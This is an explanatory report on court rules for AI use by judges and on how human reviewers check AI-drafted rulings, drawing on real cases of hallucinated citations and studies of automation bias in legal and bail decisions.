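Some rules direct reviewers to look for bias as well as error. New York's state courts require initial and continuing training for all judges and staff, and tell users to review AI content for unfair bias, stereotypes and prejudice, according to Bloomberg Government's *NY Court System Issues Rules for AI Use by Judges, Staff*. A reviewer reading a single draft can spot a stereotype but usually can't tell whether the tool treats one group of claimants worse than another, because that requires comparing many cases.

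### Systems that nobody can inspect

The Indian draft would ban any "undisclosed, opaque, or unexplainable" AI system from court processes that may materially affect a person's rights or liberty. Even a chief justice could not relax this ban. However, an earlier clause would require only heightened scrutiny and restrictions for the same systems in high-risk uses.

The ban's scope is unclear. The draft defines a black box as a system, typically built with deep learning, whose internal logic its users cannot understand. Large language models fit that description, yet the draft expressly permits legal research and document summarisation, which its definition of a language model lists as tasks such models perform. The ban's scope then depends largely on the word "explainable", which the draft applies to a system that can give a layperson a comprehensible account of how it reached its output.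 A language model can always write such an account, whether or not it is true, and the draft includes no way to test the account's accuracy.

The CEPEJ guidelines are stricter still on paper. Courts should employ "only interpretable models that reveal their internal decision-making processes", yet the guidelines also envisage language models drafting routine orders. The Brazilian resolution defines explainability as a clear understanding, "whenever technically possible", of how the AI reaches its "decisions". A court using a language model can honestly meet only this one of the three formulas, because it requires a clear understanding only where that is technically possible. However, the resolution bans any system that prevents people from reviewing its results or makes the user absolutely dependent on them.

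The Indian draft and Brazil's rules also prohibit one kind of output instead of relying on a human check to make it safe. The Indian draft would forbid risk scores for every purpose, including bail. Brazil forbids courts to use systems that assess people's traits or behaviour to predict crime or reoffending as grounds for a decision.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act classifies systems mainly by their intended use. Its high-risk category includes tools intended to help judicial authorities research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to concrete facts. These tools are lawful but subject to extra duties. A recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the start of the Act, states that "the final decision-making must remain a human-driven activity". Recitals guide how courts interpret a law but do not create duties. The same recital excludes purely ancillary work, such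 as anonymising judgments, from the high-risk category.

The Default Assistant, which recommends whether a debt claim meets each legal requirement, would almost certainly be high-risk if a European court used it, because it applies law to facts. Software that only routes files between departments would probably not be. Tools that write summaries are harder to classify. The Act exempts some tools that only perform preparatory tasks and pose no significant risk, provided they do not profile people. A supplier could argue that a summary only prepares the judge's work. That argument is weak if the judge reads nothing else, because leaving one old card statement out of the summary could then determine whether the judge finds the claim too late.

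Ordinary chatbots also raise a problem because the classification depends on a product's intended purpose. When CEPEJ surveyed its network in October 2025, 46% of the 33 respondents confirmed that their courts used generative AI, and 74% of those mentioned standard products such as Copilot or ChatGPT. The makers do not sell these mainly as aids to judging. Under the Act, an organisation that gives a general product a new, high-risk purpose can legally become its provider, the party normally responsible for design. A court that officially adopted a chatbot for legal research might therefore have to perform the duties it expected of the supplier.

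Article 14 deals with human oversight, in five steps.

1. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use, including through a suitable interface.
2. Oversight must aim to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, both in intended use and under reasonably foreseeable misuse. A judge who approves drafts unread is arguably an example of such misuse.
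3. The measures must suit the risks, the system's autonomy and the setting. The provider either builds them in, where feasible, or specifies what the deployer (here, the court) should do.
4. The people in charge of oversight must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, watch for malfunctions and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, to disregard or reverse the output, and to stop the system.
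5. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, at least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions.

The last step sets the number of reviewers and has them work separately, and a related article requires the system's log to identify them. This shows that the legislators could prescribe a specific check, but they prescribed nothing comparable for tools that help decide lawsuits. For those tools, Article 14 ensures that a reviewer can reject an output but does not oblige the judge to verify any.

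The Act's treatment of automation bias is similarly limited. Article 14 describes it as a possible tendency to rely or over-rely automatically on a system's output, and singles out systems that give information or recommendations for human decisions, which include most court tools. But the Act places the duty on the provider, who has to make users aware of the tendency. A provider could plausibly comply with clear instructions and an on-screen warning, even if judges kept accepting wrong drafts at the same rate.

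The court also has a duty to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. This gives a judge with an unmanageable caseload some grounds to complain. But neither the provider's duty nor the court's makes it a breach for a trained reviewer to accept a wrong output.

Automation bias would be difficult to prove in a single case. If a clerk approves a recommendation that misstates the date of last payment, the clerk may have trusted the software too much or may have misread the page, as people also do without software. Telling the two apart requires an experiment that compares how reviewers perform with and without the tool. A litigant cannot run such an experiment, and the Act does not expressly require the court to run one.

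CEPEJ goes further, though its recommendations are not legally binding. It warns of a "bubble effect", in which a judge impressed by an efficient system stops consulting the original databases and documents. It asks designers not to maximise a model's persuasiveness, and says judges should be free to opt out of AI suggestions and should never have to justify departing from one. The last recommendation is sensible, because a judge who can accept a draft with a click but must write a paragraph to reject it has a reason to accept it.

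### Records and consequences

The rules require more records about AI systems than about the people who check the output. Under the Indian draft, each court would keep a register of approved tools, with their audits and any incidents, and would declare its own AI use on a set form. Transcripts would need a certificate. For other output, an officer would have to record the reasons for skipping verification but would not have to record having done it. A file with no record could therefore mean that the officer checked the output or forgot to.

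CEPEJ wants courts to document any use of generative AI in judicial decision-making, and holds that parties have a right to know which elements of a decision AI assisted. Under the English guidance, by contrast, judges are not generally obliged to describe the research or preparatory work behind a judgment. The AI Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically and deployers to keep those logs for at least six months. A log might usefully show that a judge approved a draft two minutes after opening it, but it would not show what the judge compared the draft with.

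The texts all refer to responsibility, but they differ on who answers for an unchecked error. English judges are personally responsible for material produced in their name, although the guidance sets no penalty for failing to verify it. The American interim guidance also holds accountable those who approve the use of AI, which partly addresses Elish's concern about the "moral crumple zone". The Indian draft, by contrast, places accountability "exclusively" on the officer who decided with AI's help, and it rules out the system's opacity or a hallucination as an excuse. CEPEJ would have the state pay for harm from judicial errors or failures of generative AI, so that an injured party need not first work out who was at fault.

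Other penalties apply to the tool. Brazilian courts must discontinue a system if it turns out to fall under one of the bans or if they cannot remove its discriminatory bias. India's committees could suspend a tool after a prohibited use, and a party harmed by that use could apply to the court for an order. Failing to verify an output is not on the list of prohibited uses, so a litigant harmed by an unchecked summary would have to rely on whatever remedies ordinary law offers.

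### Time, method and standard

The English guidance, the CEPEJ guidelines and the Indian draft set no minimum time for a check and no maximum number of cases per reviewer. CEPEJ comes closest by asking courts to evaluate the effect on workload during the first phase of adoption. A court could respond by giving judges more time, or by assigning them more cases to fill the time saved.

There is nearly as little guidance on method. CEPEJ sensibly asks judges for a critical, "even dissenting" attitude, but does not specify whether a judge should form a view before opening the draft, or whether a second person should look for what the draft left out. Mondaq's *Critical Analysis Of India's Draft Regulations For Use Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) similarly criticises the Indian regulations for declaring human primacy without dealing adequately with automation bias or prescribing how review should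 work in practice. The regulations also require anyone who restricts or refuses an AI tool to give written reasons, and include a presumption that adoption is right unless proved otherwise, so a court could find it easier to introduce a tool than to design a good check for it.

Rules can reasonably leave the method of review open, because checking a transcript has little in common with checking a sentencing draft, and detailed rules about how judges must think could threaten their independence. But those reasons do not apply to measuring the results of review. The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to declare their systems' accuracy, but it requires no such figure for the people who review the output. The English, Indian and CEPEJ texts set no detection rate either. Two courts could both truthfully report that a judge had reviewed and approved every draft, even if one court's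 reviewers found nine of every ten errors and the other's found only two.

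## Checking a draft ruling against the law and the case file

Since the rules leave the method of review open, judges and clerks have to devise their own. The work divides into seven steps.

1. Confirm that each cited authority exists.
2. Confirm that each quotation appears in it.
3. Read whether the authority supports the point.
4. Confirm that it is still good law.
5. Trace each factual statement to the case file.
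6. Look for arguments and evidence that the draft leaves out.
7. Test whether the result follows.

The paragraph below and both cases in it are invented. It concerns a debt claim in an imaginary jurisdiction where a creditor has four years to sue, as in California.

> The claim is in time. The four years run from the last payment (*Orme v Castell*). A creditor's sworn statement "is sufficient proof of the date of last payment" (*Harlow Finance v Reed*). The company's records manager swears that the defendant last paid on 4 December 2022, and the company filed its claim on 10 March 2025. The court gives judgment for the company for $6,480.

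### Finding the authority

A reviewer looks up each cited case by name and reference in a maintained legal database and compares the result with the draft. A librarian can do this without knowing the field, and software can do most of it. The database contains *Harlow* but not *Orme v Castell*, so the clerk deletes *Orme*. This weakens the draft little, because the statute sets the same rule.

A reviewer has to check that the name and reference in each citation belong to the same case. In Johannesburg, an acting judge ordered that two children stay at their private school while their father sought leave to appeal. Wright (2026), in *FJL v TGO*, upheld that order and declined to discuss AI. Judge Opperman agreed with the result but wrote separately about discrepancies in the acting judge's ruling. Both sides accepted that there were 11, though Opperman's table has 12 entries. The ruling cited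 one case, *Lubbe v Volkswagon SA*, in five paragraphs, but that case does not exist. Eight entries are real cases with wrong or conflicting references. For example, the reference given for a case about Tyte Security Services belongs to an unrelated case, *Masako v Masako*. A hurried reviewer who searched by only the name or only the reference would have found a real case and could have missed the error.

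The father's lawyers found these errors, and a bar librarian and a court researcher confirmed them. Opperman thought AI was the most plausible explanation for *Lubbe* but made no finding that the acting judge had used it. Opperman referred the matter to the body that regulates lawyers.

In August 2025, a junior civil judge in Vijayawada, India, cited four cases that do not exist when she rejected objections to a court-appointed commissioner's report in a property dispute. Tilhari, in *Civil Revision Petition No. 2487 of 2025*, records that she told the High Court of Andhra Pradesh she had used an AI tool for the first time and believed its references were genuine. She tried to trace the cases only after the High Court asked about them. One of the four citations, as Tilhari reproduces it, gives the year as 1071. This kind of failure is the easiest to prevent, since a few minutes with a law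 database would have shown that none of the four cases existed.

A failed search doesn't always mean that a case is invented. Tilhari quotes an English judgment in which the solicitors' regulator listed some 27 authorities that its opponent had cited and that it said did not exist. The English judge thought the regulator was wrong about two of them. The litigant had added a letter to the name of one real case and attributed another to the wrong court.

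### Comparing the quotation

The reviewer next opens each authority and searches for the quoted words. Software does this well if it has the full text, but it should compare the whole passage, because a quotation can be only partly genuine. In *FJL v TGO*, a passage attributed to *S v Smith* came from two other judgments. Another quotation was largely accurate but included a sentence that was not in the original.

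In *Pooja Ramesh Singh v. Jammu and Kashmir Bank Ltd* (2026), the Supreme Court of India looked up six authorities that an insolvency tribunal in Mumbai had relied on. According to the bank, the tribunal had found them through its own research. Three of the six authorities did not exist. Two were real cases with correct references, but they did not contain the paragraphs the tribunal attributed to them. The sixth combined a real judgment's reference with the wrong case name and an invented paragraph. A reviewer who checked only whether the cases existed would have passed at least two of the six. An appeal tribunal had already repeated the whole list in its own judgment without noticing the errors.

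BV Nagarathna, a judge of the same court, has complained that false quotations from real judgments are extremely difficult to verify, according to the Financial Express' *What Supreme Court said on AI-drafted pleas by lawyers*. Comparing a quotation with the judgment is easy, but it is burdensome to open every case, including the ones a judge knows well enough to skip.

In the invented draft, the search succeeds. The quoted words are in *Harlow*, exactly as the draft gives them.

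### Reading the authority and what came after it

However, the draft quotes only part of the sentence, which continues in *Harlow* with "unless the debtor disputes it". A lawyer who read the paragraph would see the omission, which a program that only matches text would miss. Whether an authority supports a point is a legal question, so this step needs a clerk or judge who reads enough of the case to know its facts and what the court decided.

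In June 2025, Judge Neals's chambers in New Jersey issued an opinion refusing to dismiss a lawsuit by shareholders of CorMedix, a drug company. Checking failed at this step, among others. Neals (2025) explained in a letter to the federal courts' administrators that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for legal research, against chambers policy and without telling anyone. Staff then issued an early draft by mistake. The opinion attributed false quotations to the defendants and to earlier decisions, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Scrutinizes Federal Judges’ Apparent AI Use in Drafting Error-Ridden Rulings*. It also stated that courts in cited cases had refused to dismiss claims that they had dismissed. Those cases were real, so a search for their names would not have revealed the errors.

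A lawyer for CorMedix pointed out the errors in a letter on 22 July, although the company was not asking Neals to reconsider, according to the ABA Journal's *Federal judge withdraws opinion after lawyer points out fake quotes*. Neals withdrew the opinion the next day. In late August he issued a corrected opinion and again declined to dismiss the suit, according to Law360's *Grassley Probes Judges' Possible AI Use In Faulty Rulings*.

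Another English case that Tilhari quotes gives some idea of how many errors this step has to catch. A judicial assistant checked 45 citations that a claimant and his solicitor had put before the court and found that 18 of the cases did not exist. Many of the other 27 did not contain the quotations attributed to them, did not support the point they were cited for, or had nothing to do with the application.

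Giving a language model access to a legal database makes it less likely to invent cases, but errors in summarising real decisions are harder to eliminate (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*, 2026). An older test of three commercial research tools with such access found hallucination rates of 17% to 33%. The tools' models have changed since, so a court should not treat those figures as current error rates.

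A case that supports the point may no longer be the law. Most legal databases include a citator, which lists later decisions that mention a case and usually flags any that overruled it. Running the citator is mechanical, but a lawyer has to read the later decision to know whether it affects the point. The citator may also miss a very recent ruling, or a statute that changed the rule without mentioning the case. One judge in Jaitley and colleagues' survey likes how Westlaw, a legal database, uses AI to summarise later courts' criticism of a case. The summaries make the right decision quicker to find, but they are also AI output, so the reviewer still has to read the decision itself.

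The citator entry for *Harlow* lists a 2024 ruling in which a higher court held that a creditor's sworn statement counts only if the creditor attaches the account record. *Harlow* still applies, but more narrowly, so the reviewer now has a reason to look for that record.

### Tracing the facts

The reviewer finds the page of the file that supports each factual statement in the draft. Court staff without legal training can check names, dates and sums. Checking a phrase such as "the defendant admitted" requires someone who can judge whether the document legally counts as an admission.

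In the invented case, the records manager's declaration on page 31 gives 4 December 2022 as the date of the last payment. The filing date and the sum are also right. But the entry for that day in the account record on page 34 is a $25 credit labelled "adjustment". A reviewer who only confirms that the declaration contains the date will not see that entry.

A simple check of names would have caught errors in Judge Wingate's order of 20 July 2025, which temporarily blocked a Mississippi law against diversity programmes in public schools. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee, the order named plaintiffs and defendants who were not parties, misquoted the state law, made factual statements that the record did not support and referred to four people who do not appear in the case. Wingate (2025) explained that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to gather public information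 from the court's record of the case. The state's lawyers noticed the errors, and the court replaced the order three days later.

Statements about what the lawyers argued also need to be checked against the case file. The Johannesburg ruling recorded that the mother's junior counsel had supplied some of the incorrect references. Reading her written argument would have shown that it contained none of them. Opperman noted that the matter had caused her much strife, since a lawyer's reputation depends on not misleading the court.

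### Looking for what is missing

To find an omission, the reviewer has to work in the opposite direction, from the file to the draft.

A ruling need not mention everything in the file. In *Vodacom v Makate*, South Africa's Constitutional Court held that a court must apply its reasoning to the material issues and reach a conclusion on them (Milo 2026, *The Honourable Mr Justice Claude*). To check a draft against that standard, a reviewer can read what each side filed before opening the draft, and list the issues the court has to decide, with each party's main points. The reviewer also lists the evidence, noting what each document tends to prove, and then marks where the draft deals with each item. If the draft omits an item, the reviewer should either be able to explain why it doesn't matter or ask for the draft to address it.

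Court staff can list the documents in the case file, but deciding which are material takes legal knowledge, and the final decision belongs to the judge. The list should come from the file itself, because if the reviewer takes it from an AI summary, any document the summary missed will be absent from both the draft and the check. It also helps to make the list before reading the draft, because someone who has just read a confidently worded draft may look through the file for confirmation of it.

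Finding relevant law that the draft omits requires a separate search. Tilhari warns that AI research tools may lack access to all the relevant law, misunderstand the question or overlook important authorities. A clerk can start with the cases the losing side cited, which the draft should either follow or distinguish, and then search for decisions that reached the opposite result.

A second language model can help if the reviewer gives it the case file and asks what the draft leaves out. The reviewer can easily verify any omission it finds by opening the page it cites. If it finds nothing, the reviewer learns much less, because there is nothing to check and the second model may have missed the same document as the first.

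The parties can also do some of the checking. The American Arbitration Association offers an AI arbitrator for low-value construction disputes without witnesses. Milo explains that the system summarises each side's submissions and has the parties check the summary before it drafts an award, which a human arbitrator then reviews. A party is more likely than anyone else to notice if the summary omits its best argument.

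None of these methods helps a reviewer notice a point that is missing from the case file. In most of the Los Angeles debt cases, the defendant never responded, so the file contained no defence to check the draft against. Reviewers of those cases need a checklist of what the law requires, such as the seven requirements that Worledge and colleagues used.

The defendant in the invented case has no lawyer, and her defence is a handwritten letter on page 48. She writes that she stopped paying in June 2019, and she encloses bank statements for December 2022 that show no payment to the company. Every fact in the draft is accurate, but it mentions neither the letter nor the statements.

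### Testing the result

The reviewer sets out the legal conditions, fills in the verified facts and checks whether the conclusion follows. *Harlow* allows a court to rely on a creditor's sworn statement unless the debtor disputes it. This debtor disputes it, so the court cannot rely on the statement to establish when she last paid, and the draft gives no other reason for its conclusion. If she last paid in June 2019, the time limit expired in June 2023 and the company sued 21 months too late. If the company proves that the $25 credit was a payment, it may still win. The judge has to decide between these accounts, probably after hearing evidence.

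Checking a draft ruling against the law and the case file is the least mechanical step, and fluent writing can hide the need for it. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues, 2025) tested three language models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 4 Sonnet, on the Polish appeal-chamber exam. The models did satisfactorily on the multiple-choice test of legal knowledge, but none passed the practical part, in which candidates have two hours to write a legal analysis of a set of facts. Their weaknesses included wrongly cited provisions and poor logical argument, though the best answers could look professional to a non-expert. The researchers also had language models mark the answers, and those marks often differed from the examiners'. Models have improved greatly since then, as the choice-of-law experiment showed, so these results don't show how often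 a current model's reasoning fails.

A ruling can also reach the correct result while citing cases that do not exist, like *Orme* in the invented draft. Courts disagree about what should happen to such a ruling. In the Vijayawada case, Tilhari upheld the order, holding that non-existent citations alone are no ground for setting an order aside if the judge has applied the right principles correctly.

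The defendants took the case to the Supreme Court of India. In a February 2026 interim order, *Gummadi Usha Rani v. Sure Mallikarjuna Rao*, two judges declared that basing a decision on fake judgments is misconduct and not merely an error. They told the trial court not to proceed on the disputed report in the meantime. By May they were proposing guidelines for judges and lawyers, according to the Hindustan Times' *Supreme Court plans guidelines for AI use in drafting judgments*. In July the same two judges went further in *Pooja Ramesh Singh*, holding that a ruling based on hallucinated precedents is "no decision in the eyes of the law", whether the false material affected it directly or indirectly.

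In Johannesburg, Opperman decided the school dispute again using real authorities and reached the same result. Beyond accuracy, Opperman's reasons were that other people must be able to find and check the law a court applies, and that "judicial authority must remain human, accountable and transparent".

The Indian Supreme Court's approach gives judges a strong reason to look up their citations. But it sends parties who may have been right all along back to the beginning, and in the Mumbai case the insolvency application dates from 2023. The approach targets invented authorities, which are the easiest errors to detect, so it would not cover a ruling that cited only real cases but ignored the defendant's letter. Opperman's approach requires more work from the appeal court but gives the parties an answer.

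### Who does the work in chambers

After their errors became public, Neals and Wingate both changed their routines. Neals replaced a spoken ban on using generative AI for research or drafting with a written one, and strengthened his chambers' review of draft opinions. The review is probably more useful than the written ban, because the intern had already ignored the spoken one.

Wingate now requires a second law clerk to review every draft independently before it reaches him. Staff must also print all the cited cases from Westlaw and attach them to the final draft. With the printouts, a reviewer can easily check that the cases exist, are quoted accurately and support the points they are cited for. However, none of the four faults in his order that the Senate committee listed concerned a cited case. The second clerk could catch errors like those only by checking the draft against the court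 record and the statute, and Wingate does not say in his letter whether the clerk must do so.

Both chambers already used citation-checking software with built-in AI, and both judges wrote that their clerks verify its results, but neither draft had reached that stage. The other side's lawyers found the errors in both cases, and Senator Chuck Grassley feared that the errors might have gone unnoticed if a party had been poor or had no lawyer, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Calls on the Federal Judiciary to Formally Regulate AI Use*.

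Less is known about how other federal judges organise this work. In December 2025, Jaitley and colleagues emailed a survey to a random sample of 502 of the 1,738 judges in the courts they studied, and 112 responded. Because judges chose whether to respond, those with strong views on AI may be over-represented. Only six of the respondents sit on appeal courts.

Legal research was the most common use. About 30% of the judges used AI for it themselves, and about 40% reported that others in their chambers did. Only 1.8% used it to draft documents filed in cases, such as orders and opinions. The true figures may be higher, because fifteen judges who said they did not use AI in their work had reported using at least one of the listed AI tools a few questions earlier.

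AI policies vary between chambers. A third of the judges permit their staff to use AI, and some of those encourage it. Another 20.4% formally prohibit it, 17.6% discourage it without a formal ban and 24.1% have no official policy. These categories overlap in practice, since some judges who chose "prohibited" allow research on Westlaw and some who chose "permitted" forbid using AI for drafting. About 45% of the judges said that their court administration had not provided any training, and another 16% were not sure. About three quarters of those offered training attended it.

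One judge reported requiring staff to verify all AI-generated information independently, and another reported treating the citation of a hallucinated case as grounds for dismissal. A third said that a clerk, out of curiosity, had asked an AI tool for a memo on a question she had already researched, and that 10 of the 11 cases it cited were fake. Her earlier research allowed her to recognise the problem, though this is an anecdote about an unnamed tool.

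These rules work only if the reviewer knows which material came from AI, and some judges told Jaitley and colleagues that they did not know whether their staff used it. One judge with no official policy avoids this problem by holding people responsible for the accuracy of their work, however they produced it: "I really don't care about the source, I care about the result being correct." Under that rule, a reviewer would have had to check the research by Neals's intern even without knowing it came from ChatGPT.

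## How often human reviewers catch the machine's errors

Clerks who know exactly how to check a draft will still miss some of its errors. The only way to learn how many is to give reviewers material in which someone else has already found the errors, and count how many the reviewers catch.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, treats finding errors as a signal detection task, a model that psychologists also apply to radiologists looking for tumours. The reviewer must have the right information, notice the cues in it, and judge whether they amount to an error. In the invented debt case, a clerk given only the draft would not see the defendant's letter. A clerk with the whole file might skip page 48, or read the letter and dismiss it as an excuse.

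### Scoring a reviewer

Suppose a tool answers 100 yes-or-no questions about a set of case files and gets 10 wrong. A reviewer accepts or rejects each answer.

| | Reviewer accepts | Reviewer rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Tool is wrong (10) | 3 missed errors | 7 errors caught |
| Tool is right (90) | 86 correct acceptances | 4 false alarms |

Reviewers catch 7 of the machine's 10 errors, a detection rate of 70%. They also reject 4 of its 90 correct answers, a false-alarm rate of 4.4%. The three missed errors and four false alarms leave seven wrong answers after review, compared with ten before it.

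Over-reliance means accepting an error that the reviewer would have avoided without the tool, so the table doesn't show how much of it there was. If the reviewer would have got two of the three missed points right alone, only those two count as over-reliance. Many studies count every accepted error, so they can report more over-reliance than studies with an unaided comparison group. Under-reliance means rejecting a correct recommendation, and it accounts for all four false alarms.

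### The Los Angeles debt cases

Worledge and colleagues, most of them at Stanford, included such a group in their study of default judgments. They also measured how well the court had been doing without AI. The court had granted the debt buyer a default judgment in all 188 cases. Trained law students rechecked the files, averaging 14 minutes per case.

They found that 4% of the cases had a defect that should have prevented judgment altogether, such as a claim filed too late or missing evidence of who owned the debt. In 10%, the company had asked for more than its complaint allowed, so the court should have awarded less. In 32%, the company should have had to correct its papers first. The court sends its staff as many as 30,000 of these requests a year, and its research attorneys spend about four minutes on each. If the sample is typical, Los Angeles alone may issue over a thousand judgments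 a year that it should have refused.

About half the sample came from requests for judgment, which the court could have rejected. It rejected none on the requirements studied, although six had defects that should have prevented judgment. Six cases are too few to estimate a detection rate precisely, but the human reviewers AI would assist were plainly catching few defects.

The Default Assistant extracts quotes and locates them in the file before it writes a recommendation. The model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, works from either four or ten retrieved pages for each part of a requirement. The program searches the file for each quote, allowing for small differences in wording and spacing, and replaces the model's copy with the file's text. Earlier research cited by Worledge and colleagues found that extracting quotes first produces fewer unsupported claims than writing the answer and citations together.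 This method doesn't help if the decisive page was never retrieved.

For the trial, the researchers recruited 66 law students and trained them for 80 minutes in a course they had designed with one of the court's attorneys. They randomly divided the students into two groups, which worked in separate rooms with the same files and online checklist. Only one group saw the assistant's recommendations and quotes. Students had up to ten minutes per case, and the website marked any requirement they had not reached as satisfied.

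Students with the assistant were 6.0% more accurate on the average requirement, a gain of 5.3 percentage points. They were also 25.9% faster, which saved about 13 seconds per requirement. Accuracy improved most for facts deep in a long file. The assistant cut errors about the balance at write-off by 62%, and errors about the last payment and the time limit by 47%. It made almost no difference to accuracy when students compared the sum requested with the sum in the complaint.

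The next table shows how often students found defects in the lawsuits and how often they wrongly reported defects in sound ones. It covers 204 reviews in each group.

| Type of defect | Reviews with the defect | Found, without and with the assistant | False alarms, without and with the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevents judgment | 11 | 73%, 82% | 18%, 9% |
| Reduces the sum | 18 | 61%, 94% | 7%, 9% |
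| Requires amendment | 44 | 86%, 89% | 31%, 18% |

The rise from 73% to 82% in the first row is a difference of one review, nine out of 11 instead of eight. The fall in false alarms rests on far more reviews, since most claims were sound. When students objected to a claim over the last payment or the time limit, they were right 41% of the time without the assistant and 57% with it. Much of the improvement therefore came from students rejecting fewer valid claims. But the court's problem is that it rejects almost nothing, and the trial provides less evidence on whether the assistant would fix that.

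### What the students' checking added

Unaided students were right 88.4% of the time on average across the seven requirements, compared with 92.7% for the assistant alone and 93.7% for students using the assistant. Most of the gain therefore came from the software. The students' checking added about one percentage point, and the study did not show that this difference was statistically significant.

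The assistant was wrong on 7.3% of the points, and the students who checked its work were wrong on 6.3%. This small improvement is surprising, because Worledge and colleagues also report that the students caught most of the assistant's mistakes. If the students had done only that, their error rate would have been below 3.7%, so they must also have rejected correct recommendations on at least 2.6% of the points. On the comparison between request and complaint, the assistant scored 93% alone and 91% with a student checking it.

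Some students also over-relied on the assistant. For each requirement, the researchers found only a few cases in which an assisted student accepted a wrong recommendation on a point that an unaided student got right. Students more often gained by accepting a correct recommendation, which is why the assistant helped overall.

These results may not hold at the court. The students were new to the work, while court staff have often handled hundreds of cases over months. The students also had more than twice as long per case and a checklist that the court doesn't normally use, and both probably helped the unaided group. Everyone worked in a single four-hour session, which is too short to show whether reviewers grow careless after months with a tool that is usually right. Worledge and colleagues plan a year-long study at the court, which should be much more informative about this.

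### Judges often disregard risk scores

There is less evidence that judges accept whatever the machine recommends when it uses risk scores. The best evidence comes from Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge decides soon after an arrest whether to demand cash bail or release the person on a signature bond, which requires no deposit. A fixed formula turns the scores of the Public Safety Assessment into a recommendation for one or the other. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed 1,891 cases. The judge saw the assessment in about half of them.

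Bail decisions are usually hard to score because nobody can observe what a jailed person would have done if released. The trial gets around this by assigning cases at random, so on average both groups contain the same share of people who would commit an offence or miss a hearing if released on a signature bond. If a larger share of one group is released this way and then does either, the judge must have missed more of these people in that group. Researchers can therefore measure the difference between the two groups' error rates, but not the rates themselves.

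Showing the judge the recommendation did not significantly change how often they were wrong, in either direction, and the difference was close to zero. It did have some influence on the judge's decisions, which matched the formula in 69.9% of cases when it was hidden and 75.5% when it was shown. But when the judge saw a recommendation of cash bail, they still released the person on a signature bond 48% of the time. Following the formula every time would have led to worse decisions, mainly by imposing cash bail on people who would have stayed out of trouble.

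The analysis used interim data, but the study's design is a more basic reason for caution. Raji and Liu (2025) point out in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* that only one judge took part and saw the score only in even-numbered cases. A judge who wants to treat defendants consistently might ignore a score that is missing half the time but rely on it more if it came with every file.

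The review by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cites other research that also finds frequent overrides. When Virginia introduced a risk tool for sentencing, its influence on judges fell over time. Judges tended to be more lenient than it advised towards some groups, such as those defined by age or employment, but being Black was associated with longer sentences. A study of 62 bail judges found that some of them outperformed the algorithm. The better judges gave weight to aggravating circumstances and violent charges. The worse ones were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which is a poor predictor of misconduct.

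Experiments with lay people show a similarly small effect. Participants in Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi's *Human Decision Making with Machine Assistance* changed their predictions after seeing machine advice in only 7% of cases. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the available evidence does not suggest over-reliance on risk scores. That seems right in general, but a judge who rejects many recommendations may still accept the wrong ones.

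### Warnings change confidence more than decisions

In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled that judges may use risk scores only if the scores come with a set of warnings about their limits. Engel and Grgić-Hlača (2021) tested whether such warnings work in *Machine advice with a warning about machine limitations*. The researchers gave 878 Americans with jury experience fifty past cases, and knew whether each defendant had reoffended within two years.

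The warnings changed participants' estimates of the risk and their confidence, but not their decisions on bail, according to Max Planck Law's summary of the article. Participants didn't get better at identifying people who went on to reoffend. Putting the warnings in plainer language made no real difference, and neither did telling participants how inaccurate the predictions were.

The researchers then added feedback, a reward for correct answers and strong graphical warnings. Together these made participants follow the advice less, but participants rejected it more often when it was closer to the truth. A general warning can make people suspicious without showing them which recommendation is wrong. The participants weren't judges, who may respond differently. Still, the result casts doubt on whether an on-screen message can satisfy the duty in Article 14 of the EU AI Act on awareness of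 automation bias.

### Why a draft may be harder to resist than a score

Automation bias is clearer where software completes the whole task. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people who could program in Python to supervise an AI coding agent. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code had a hidden defect but passed the basic checks that participants had to run. Participants were told in the instructions that passing did not guarantee the code was correct.

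Participants found and fixed the defect in 28 of 71 such tasks (39%). In 79% of the misses where they rated their confidence, they rated it four or five out of five. Successful reviews took 10.8 minutes, compared with 5.8 for failed ones. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the defects and beginners 17%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

In other tasks the checks failed visibly and showed participants what was wrong. When the next task had a hidden defect, participants caught it half the time. When one correct task came in between, they caught only one of 11 defects. The last figure comes from six people, but it suggests that the alertness produced by a visible failure fades quickly.

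A draft ruling resembles this code more than it resembles a risk score. It is already complete, and it can pass the basic checks, with real cases and accurate quotes, while leaving out the defendant's best argument. A bail judge has to decide about the defendant anyway and often knows things the score leaves out. Ignoring the score adds no work, whereas rejecting a draft ruling means writing another one.

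The order in which a judge sees the material probably matters too. A judge can form a view of a defendant before comparing it with the algorithm's score, but may well read a machine-written draft before the case file. Several experiments have found that people who see an AI system's explanation before making up their minds tend to anchor on it.

This comparison is partly conjecture, since programmers reviewing code do different work from judges applying law. The Los Angeles students also reviewed text written by a language model, and they rejected a fair number of correct recommendations. But the Default Assistant presented each point for a separate decision, with the evidence beside it, instead of presenting a finished judgment. This format may have made it easier to disagree.

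### Explanations that let people check the answer

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it helps a person verify the answer. Its example is a maze. If software only states that a route to the exit exists, a person has to trust it or solve the maze. If the software draws the route, the person can check whether the line crosses a wall. This check takes little time and works even if the software is wrong more often than the person.

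Most explanations that researchers have tested show which factors counted most in the software's prediction, such as a defendant's age or record. A judge can find these factors sensible even when the prediction is wrong. No document in the file establishes whether someone will reoffend, so a judge can't verify an explanation of a risk score the way a person can verify one for the maze.

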